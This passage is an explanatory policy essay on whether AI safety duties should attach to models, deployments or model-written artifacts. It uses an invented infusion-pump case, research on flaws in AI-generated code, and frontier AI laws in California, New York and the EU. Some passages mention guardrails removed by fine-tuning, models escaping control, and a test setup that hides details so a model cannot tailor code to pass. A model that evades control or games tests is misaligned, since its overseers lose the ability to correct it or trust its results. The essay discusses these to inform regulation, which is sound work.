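# Should AI Safety Obligations Attach to the Model, the Deployment, or What It Produces?

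## Models, deployments and artifacts: what a safety duty can attach to

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, such as summarizing text, generating images or writing computer code. Most of what its makers do to manage the risks is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, though a few governments have begun to turn those practices into law. Any such law needs a point of attachment, which is the thing or person whose features trigger the duty. The choice of attachment point determines who has to look for a danger. A legislature could aim a rule at every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, every company above a certain size, every use in a hospital, or all software that controls a medical device, however it was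 made.

A rule has to distinguish four things that everyday talk about AI blurs. A *model* consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted by training, and an architecture, which determines how a computer combines those numbers with an input. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools, prompts and filters that make it usable. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 its model was GPT-3.5. A *deployment* is the use of a system by particular people for a particular purpose, so a single system can have millions of deployments. An *artifact* is an output that persists and that people can use without the model, such as source code, a compiled program, a design file for a machine part or a DNA sequence.

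### The infusion pump

An invented case shows how the four relate. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. It is a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Its firmware, the software stored in the device, includes a dose-limit routine that blocks any rate above a safe maximum. An engineer at the pump maker uses a general model to write this routine, reviews the code and compiles it into the firmware. The model's developer retires the model a year later, but hospitals use the pump for ten years.

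By the time most patients are treated with the pump, the model, the system and the deployment are all gone, but the artifact is still running. Anyone who has the source code can copy it into another product or change a few lines. Compiling translates it into instructions for a processor and usually strips out the comments and names that might hint at where it came from. Withdrawing the model does not affect the copies. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines recall as returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Someone could do all of that to the system that wrote the dose-limit routine, and every pump would keep running that routine.

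### Where a model ends and a system begins

The definition of a model given above follows *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026). They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and its related terms. Most of the official wording comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mainly wealthy countries, which drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a representation of the outside world that a software agent consults before it acts. The OECD kept that meaning in 2019. By 2024 it was also using the word for the part of a system that turns inputs into outputs, and Sun and colleagues list five senses from a single OECD document, some of them in conflict. The OECD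 had expressly left liability out of its definition of an AI system, but lawmakers then used the wording in a statute that imposes obligations.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler test, under which a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, because parameters cannot produce anything without it. The model therefore includes its weights and any adapter (a small set of extra trained parameters that someone attaches to a finished model). It does not include a system prompt (the standing instructions that a business writes for its chatbot) or a database that the system searches for answers. Filters on inputs and outputs count as part of the model only if they contain trained parameters.

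The boundary is less clear in commercial practice. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues concede that readers could call their boundary arbitrary, and do not settle whether the tools available to an AI agent are part of the system.

The AI Act does not define "AI model", as the conference abstract of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. *Recital 97* adds only that models are not systems on their own and need something further, such as a user interface, to become one. In July 2026, legislators amended Article 3 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which narrowed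 the meaning of "safety component" and added two definitions of company size but left "AI model" undefined.

This matters most when one company alters another's model, because a large enough change makes the company that altered it a provider with its own duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025, only a significant modification has this effect, and one test is whether the change used a third of the computing that went into the original training. Sun and colleagues doubt that computing is the right measure, because a little further training can remove a model's safety guardrails, while much more training may change its behavior less.

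Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish a model from the system built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another firm's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write such text was inherent in the model, but the court attributed the fault to their system prompts, safety settings and interaction design. Italy's data protection authority also acted against the system when it restricted ChatGPT in 2023, although part of its complaint concerned personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, but the company did not say publicly whether it had removed any of that data from the model, so the order may have left the model unchanged.

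The dose-limit routine is neither a model nor a system in this sense, because it contains no trained parameters and connects to no model. A legislature that defined both terms perfectly would still have to decide separately how to treat the code.

### Developer, deployer and integrator

Three kinds of business handle the routine or the tools behind it. The *developer* trains the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are therefore few and easy to find. The AI Act calls the developer a *provider*, a term that covers anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything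 except personal, non-professional activity. An *integrator* builds an artifact into a larger product and sells or runs that product.

The Act has no equivalent of the integrator. Its "downstream provider" is a company whose AI system has a model integrated into it, whereas the pump maker integrates only what a model produced. The pump maker is a deployer while its engineer is using the model and an integrator once the code is in the firmware. A hospital that buys the pump is not deploying AI under these definitions.

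Academic work on regulation tends to have the same gap. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) asks whom in the development chain a regulator should target, and divides the chain between the creator of a general-purpose model and the developer who adapts it to an application. It also reasonably warns that enforcement against individual application developers might miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over the technology's direction. But the pump maker fits neither category, because it has neither created a general-purpose model nor adapted one.

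### Duties in advance and liability after harm

A safety law may require a company to test a product, report on it to an authority or get approval before selling it, and a company that fails to do so breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the European Commission's AI Office of them, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show that the system meets a list of requirements, a process called conformity assessment.

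Liability starts from an injury, and a court decides who must pay for it. The victim has to prove either that someone was careless or, under strict liability, only that a defective product caused the harm. Incident reporting falls in between because the duty arises after something has gone wrong, but the company owes it to a regulator and fulfills it without paying compensation.

Each approach has a weakness that a long-lived artifact makes worse. A duty imposed in advance depends on somebody guessing where the hazard will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. In the pump case, the developer finished testing the model before any engineer asked it for a dose-limit routine. Liability requires less foresight from the regulator, but the injured patient has to trace the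 harm to its cause and find a defendant who still exists and can pay. By the pump's eighth year, the model may no longer be available to examine.

### Upstream and downstream safety

These legal choices reflect two professional traditions, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares from the standpoint of safety engineering. The paper calls AI developers' work on the model itself upstream safety. Developers assess what the model can do, largely apart from any one application, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack or escape human control. They run standard tests and hire experts to attack the model (red teaming), then retrain it or add safeguards in response to what they find.

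Downstream safety concerns what can go wrong in one setting. It is the older discipline, with roots in the space and military programs of around 1950. It starts from a hazard, a situation that could cause harm. An example from McDermid and colleagues is a wrong dosage rate on a syringe pump. Analysts work down from the hazard to the faults that might cause it, such as a sticking valve, or up from known faults to their effects on the whole device. Designers then add backups, use components that fail in different ways, or demand stronger evidence for critical software, so that no single failure produces the hazard. The result is often a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

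Safety engineers have learned from experience to insist on a stated use. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Some standards allow engineers to analyze a component apart from any particular product, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard even for something as simple as an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering every arrangement took more work than analyzing an actual design, and for a general model there is no list of arrangements to cover.

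Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and that the malice lies in the web page it links to, which the model never receives. They think the argument also holds for accidents, but more weakly. It holds fairly well for the pump accident, because a request for a dose-limit routine may include the table of maximum rates but omit how the motor behaves at low speed or which units the nurses on a given ward type in.

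Cullen O'Keefe argued in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that the claim is too general. He wrote that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The pump example also supports his objection. If the model tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, its developer could find the tendency and train it away for every later user, whereas each pump maker would have to catch it separately.

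Engineers call such a shared flaw a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because of one fault. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. A medical device regulator would struggle to notice this, since it has neither the legal power nor the staff to look beyond its own field. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators supply that knowledge to each industry's regulators, and they sketch a modular safety case that combines both kinds of evidence.

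Their scheme does not cover the pump, though. They hold that upstream findings need to inform downstream analysis only when someone derives a special-purpose AI, say for steering a ship, from a general model. They set aside direct use, in which a person gives a general model a task. The pump maker's engineer used the model directly, and the result went into a medical device.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons that traditional safety arguments break down for AI. Compiled firmware avoids this problem because it does not change when a developer updates the model that produced it, so an update can neither break nor repair the dose-limit routine.

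### Three tests for a point of attachment

Wherever a law attaches a duty, it matters who can recognize the hazard. That requires knowing both the flaw and the setting in which it does harm, and one company may know the flaw while another knows the setting. The pump maker knows its drugs, motors and alarms. The developer may know which kinds of error its model tends to make, but it has commercial reasons not to share this.

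The pump maker and the model developer also differ in their ability to remove the hazard. The pump maker can write new firmware and install it on the pumps. The developer can retrain its model, but that improves only future routines. If it has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the model either.

The last test is whether a court or regulator can hold someone to account, which requires an identifiable party that is still in business and has a provable connection to the harm. Sun and colleagues argue that a legal line between model and system is useful only where it matches a real division between actors and what each of them controls. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that treating safety as a property of models is appealing partly because it would make accountability easy to assign, with companies liable when their guarantees failed and not otherwise.

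The answers may point to different parties. Suppose the developer discovers in the pump's eighth year that its retired model often got unit conversions wrong. The developer has no list of the products that contain code the model wrote. The pump maker could correct the firmware within weeks, but it has no reason to look for the error.

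## How flaws in model-written code reach safety-critical systems

A flaw in model-written code has to get past several people and automated checks before it can hurt a patient. Suppose the pump maker's table gives each drug's maximum dose rate in micrograms per minute. The engineer pastes the table into a request for the dose-limit routine but does not mention that nurses on some wards enter doses in milligrams per hour. The model writes a routine that compares the number the nurse typed with the number in the table without converting units. One drug has a limit of 100 micrograms per minute. A nurse who mistakenly enters 60 milligrams per hour has asked for 1,000 micrograms per minute, ten times the limit, but the routine compares 60 with 100 and lets the pump run.

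The code does what the request asked for, but it is flawed because it depends on an assumption that nobody wrote down. Someone could notice that assumption at each later step.

### The request

The easiest way to prevent a missing unit conversion is to state the units in the request. Pavel and Zolfaghari (2025), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, showed how much such context can matter. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex an automotive coding task in three forms: a single line, a version with a standard list of vehicle signals, and a version that also had a code skeleton. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced a correct solution, and only from the fullest version. Many of the failed programs had syntax errors or referred to things that did not exist, which a compiler would reject. A missing unit conversion is harder to spot because the program still runs normally.

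Models also misread specialist terms. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, interviewed 11 experts at two car makers, who all agreed that this happens. Their examples came from a safety standard and communication protocols.

A safety-critical project normally has written requirements, and engineers later check the code against them. A requirement that specified the unit would expose the pump's flaw. If the requirement also omits the unit, so does every check that relies on it.

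### Generation

In 2021, tests of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code it generated for tasks that invited security mistakes. This is the best-known flaw rate for generated code, and *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) still cites it, but given its age and the choice of tasks, it is now mainly of historical interest.

Newer studies are much larger, and some compare models with people. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, each with a short description, and had three models write every function from its description. They then checked the human and model versions with static analysis, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it. C matters most for the pump because it is the usual language of embedded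 software, the software built into a device. The models that wrote the C code were fairly small: gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks from a set on which the earlier models had done badly.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined code that developers had already accepted into public projects, identified by comments crediting a tool such as ChatGPT. It matched each piece with human-written code, usually of similar length, from the same project before the project's first known use of AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked changes credited to one of five coding assistants and ran static analysis before and after each change. It covers only Python,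 JavaScript and TypeScript and has no human comparison group.

| Study | Sample | What it counts | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | 280,518 C functions, gpt-oss-20B | Functions with a defect warning | 42.4% | 45.9% |
| Improta and colleagues | 200 difficult C tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 | Functions with a defect warning | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| Improta and colleagues | The same 200 tasks | Functions with a security warning | 46.5% | 40.0% |
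| Mao and colleagues | Matched code in several languages, to the end of 2025 | Warnings per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| Mao and colleagues | The same code | High-risk warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 changes in 6,299 projects, to March 2026 | Changes that added a problem | 9.1% | No comparison |

By these counts, models write code about as clean as people do, but the results for C are less settled. Improta and colleagues found 13,565 high-severity security warnings in human C code, 5,941 in gpt-oss's and 11,491 in DeepSeek-Coder's. Mao and colleagues found more warnings per line in AI-generated C than in human C. Length explains part of the conflict, because the human functions in Improta's study averaged 26 lines, gpt-oss's 15 and DeepSeek-Coder's 7. Adjusted for length, Improta's counts come to roughly 1.8 high-severity warnings per 1,000 lines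 for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder.

The short functions are themselves a concern. Improta and colleagues attribute them to the models leaving out code such as error handling, parameter checks and the handling of unusual inputs. A dose limit is this kind of code. The gap in length seems to be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote C functions about 79% as long as the human ones.

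Static analysis would not catch the pump's flaw in any case. To an analyzer, 60 and 100 are two numbers in a valid comparison.

Safety-critical C also has stricter rules, such as MISRA C, which began in the car industry and restricts language features that can behave unpredictably. In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report from Middle East Technical University, Öztop (2026) asked six AI tools to write two routines, three times each, in full compliance with MISRA. The easier routine, a checksum, averaged 0.3 to 2.3 violations per file, depending on the tool. The harder one, which re-encodes data so that it contains no zero bytes, averaged 1.0 to 15.4. About half of the violations in the harder routine were of a single advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit point. Three were more serious because they involved pointer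 arithmetic that could lead to an invalid memory address.

Claude had the fewest violations on the harder task, but its code worked in only one run out of three. ChatGPT's code worked every time and averaged about five violations. Three runs are too few to rank the tools, and the report lists Gemini's version inconsistently, as both 3 Pro and 2.0 Flash. Still, the results show that code can work without following the rules, and vice versa.

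### Review and merging

A second engineer normally reads the code before it joins the product. A reviewer who knows how hospital wards work might ask about units, but one who doesn't will see a short, tidy function that matches the request. Three of the experts whom Nouri and colleagues interviewed had reviewed model-written code and found it easy to understand, and one thought it easier than human code. That readability helps reviewers spot mistakes in the code they are shown, but the pump's flaw is something missing from that code.

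Reviewers also have more to read. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey which found that coding agents had moved the bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for tracing the causes of bugs and so had an interest in that result. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the 1,000 leading projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It found that defects from AI lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow.

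Studies that count what happens after merging are more reassuring:

- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company followed AI-labeled changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. They also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were busier in general and not especially busy with repairs.
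- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' contributions introduced bugs slightly less often than human ones, though the difference was small.
- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed changes by Claude Code 32% less often than human changes.

However, all three depend on somebody noticing a bug, and a unit error that appears only on certain wards could go uncounted for years.

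Automated tests give the pump maker another chance to catch the flaw before merging the code. A test that enters 60 milligrams per hour would reveal it. But if the same model writes the tests from the same request, it may well test only micrograms. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes cruise-control software. The code must pass a compiler, a rule checker and a set of unit tests before it reaches a driving simulator. When a unit test fails, the system guards against a related problem by withholding the details from the model, so that the model cannot tailor its code to that test.

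Engineers seem to value tools that check code. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports a trial of a coding assistant on live C and C++ projects at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. Developers used the assistant's separate verification tool more than any of its other tools, including on code they already had. They did not fully trust the generated code even when it scored well.

### Compilation and integration

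The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, which stops many of the mistakes of weak models but few of those of stronger ones. When Nouri and colleagues had six models write driving software, 26 of CodeLlama's 40 programs failed to compile, while all of GPT-4's compiled. Ordinary numbers in C carry no units, so the compiler would accept code that compares micrograms with milligrams. An engineer could define a separate data type for each unit, and the compiler would then reject the comparison. Formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that code meets its specification, would also miss the error if the specification left out the unit.

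At integration, the routine becomes part of a working device, and how much a mistake matters depends on that device. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of weaknesses in self-driving software, bases the severity of a weakness on where it is, whether anything can trigger it, and what the vehicle would then do. A unit error that would be a nuisance in the pump's maintenance log could kill someone if it were in the dose limit.

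Nouri and colleagues tested generated code at roughly this stage, in a simulator. Their six models wrote 20 programs each for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and for a less familiar function that steers around a vehicle when braking cannot prevent a collision. The evasive-steering programs faced seven traffic scenarios. In some, another car cut in and braked when it was 0.4 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.75 seconds a skilled driver needs to react. If a program failed, the model received a written test report and one chance to correct the code.

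GPT-4 wrote a working cruise-control program in 6 of 20 first attempts, then fixed 5 of the other 14 when it corrected them. For the evasive maneuver, it succeeded once on the first attempt and once after correction. Of the five other models, Mistral wrote three working cruise-control programs and CodeGemma wrote one, and none wrote a working evasive maneuver. Corrections could also make the code worse, and six of GPT-4's revised evasive programs crashed in some scenarios or would not run at all.

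All 11 experts called the tool useful or very useful after a demonstration, but they wanted people to review and test anything meant for production. One pointed out that the model lacks context about how a function will be used. The same lack of context caused the problem with the pump.

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran the same six models on four safety-related driving tasks in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, a related study from Chalmers University of Technology and its partners. They catalogued the models' most frequent faults to show reviewers what to look for.

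Current models would almost certainly succeed more often than the models in the two experiments did, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other five had at most 34 billion parameters. But a simulator can reveal only the failures that its scenarios provoke, whichever model wrote the code. The pump maker's test bench would expose the unit error if someone thought to try an entry in milligrams per hour.

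### Operation, and how long flaws last

In the hospital, the flaw stays hidden until a nurse on an affected ward makes a mistake large enough to expose it. Staff may then report an incident, or the manufacturer may notice an unusual entry in the pump's logs.

Public software projects give some idea of how long flaws can remain. Liu and colleagues traced 464,900 problems introduced by AI-written changes and found 22.7% still present in the latest version of the code. For problems more than nine months old the share was 22.8%, so those that developers do not fix early may stay for a long time. About 89% of the problems introduced were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain, and only 6% were errors that could make a program fail. One of the more serious cases was an undefined constant that Copilot put into a test script for Intel's depth cameras, where it remained for over three weeks.

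It is unclear whether 22.7% is high or low without a comparable figure for human code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) makes a related comparison by testing whether developers rewrite AI code sooner than human code. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 contributions to 215 projects until the end of 2025. Developers changed agent-written lines at a rate about 17% lower than human-written lines when each contribution counted equally, but the difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code.

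Mao and colleagues found more follow-up work on AI-involved code over 90 days, which seems to contradict the line-by-line result. The line-by-line result is the better guide, though, because they counted later changes to whole files, which usually mix the work of many developers. Neither result shows that the code is safe, since developers may leave a line alone because it works or because nobody has looked at it.

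AI can also help find old flaws. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026 and found that a growing share of the reports involving AI proved valid. The researchers submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, and maintainers accepted 37. Outsiders usually cannot search a commercial pump's software this way because they cannot see its source code.

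### How much embedded software AI writes

Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, in which 84% of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a study that also found that verification had not kept pace.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for embedded teams, and the existing evidence is mostly qualitative. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) draws on ten senior engineers and technical experts at four companies that were still exploring whether the tools were feasible. At least one supplier, AUMOVIO, has gone further and tried such a tool in production work. Adoption may also be uneven within a project. *AI Code in the Wild* found AI mostly in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people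 still wrote most of the core logic. But its data end in 2025, and an engineer might still give a model a dose-limit routine because it is short and simple.

### When many products share one model's habits

A human programmer's misunderstanding usually stays in the products that person works on, unless someone copies the code, but a model can repeat the same mistake for many companies that share no code. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributed them to shared models. Such common-cause failures weaken the backup systems that safety engineers rely on.

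Suppose the pump has a second dose check on a separate processor, so that an overdose gets through only if both checks fail. Engineers often estimate that risk with the beta-factor model:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the probability that one check fails when the patient needs it, and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both. The first term covers shared causes, which defeat both checks at once. The second is the probability that both fail separately at the same time. With p = 0.001, the results are:

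| β | Probability that both checks fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

These illustrative values do not describe any real pump or model. They show how quickly the benefit of a second check shrinks when both checks can fail for the same reason. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the pair is about a hundred times more likely to fail than two independent checks. The last row shows the result if the maker runs the same flawed routine on both processors.

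Using a different model for the second check should lower β, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap was substantially higher between models from the same developer, models with the same architecture, and models that were individually accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common. A company that uses one model to review another's code faces the same problem.

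*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This figure cannot substitute for β, the share of software failures with a common cause, because it describes the size and direction of forecasting errors. It does suggest that a difference in brand is weak evidence that models' opinions are independent.

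Two human teams could also make the same mistake if both worked from a specification that left out the unit. A safer second check would rely on different information. For instance, a flow sensor that stops the pump above a fixed physical rate would not depend on how either routine interprets the number the nurse typed.

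## Duties on the model and on its developer

The main reason to place a duty on the model is that one correction there reaches every later user. But the legislatures that have imposed such duties were concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, not coding errors, and they wrote their definitions accordingly.

### How a compute threshold works

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that is meant to apply early needs some advance sign that a model will be powerful. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, point out that developers can estimate this number before they start and that others can verify it fairly easily. For the main stage of training, engineers often use the approximation

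C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but fall short of 10²⁶, the figure that California and New York chose.

When a model crosses the threshold, its developer takes on duties such as assessing what the model could do, deciding which safeguards it needs, telling the public or a regulator about it, and reporting serious incidents. Crossing the threshold doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Bullock and colleagues warn that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the threshold can become less suited to its purpose as training methods improve.

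California's legislature ran into this problem in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. In May the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus any model likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. The performance test would have covered powerful models that needed less computing. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that a model exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, so that the bill would not cover ordinary models as prices fell. The final bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

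California's SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarizes these as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a careless developer for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering where they were used, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

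### California's SB 53

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its start date as January 1, 2026. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

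Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report need only list a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

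Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they decide which capabilities would be dangerous, assess their models for those capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

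SB 53 lets each company decide how safe its models must be. It doesn't set a test that a model must pass or let an official stop a release. However, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely. The fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident violates the statute without facing it.

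The framework and the risk assessments deal only with "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a frontier model in at least one of these kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
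- evading the control of its developer or user

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act repeats most of California's definitions almost word for word. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original used compute to decide which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

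The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. A developer will have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They will have to pay a share of the office's costs. The Act gives injured people no right to sue under it.

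Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Congress could override all three state laws. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House circulated a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that followed in July, would require audits, incident reports and other duties that vary with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state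 AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

These are proposals, so developers still have to plan for the state laws. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own rule.

### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's compute threshold is less rigid than California's. The AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold after considering its parameters, training data, benchmark results, number of users and other criteria. It can change the threshold too, whereas California's agencies can only recommend changes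 to the definitions.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model secure; and report serious incidents. The EU requires the developer to reduce the risk, while California mainly requires it to publish a plan and follow it.

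A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then test for four named dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also give the AI Office a report on each model. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

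| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | Presumption above 10²⁵, or Commission decision |
| Company size | Over $500 million revenue for the main duties | Same as SB 53 | No test |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, plus a disclosure filing | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
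| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |

### Regulating the company instead

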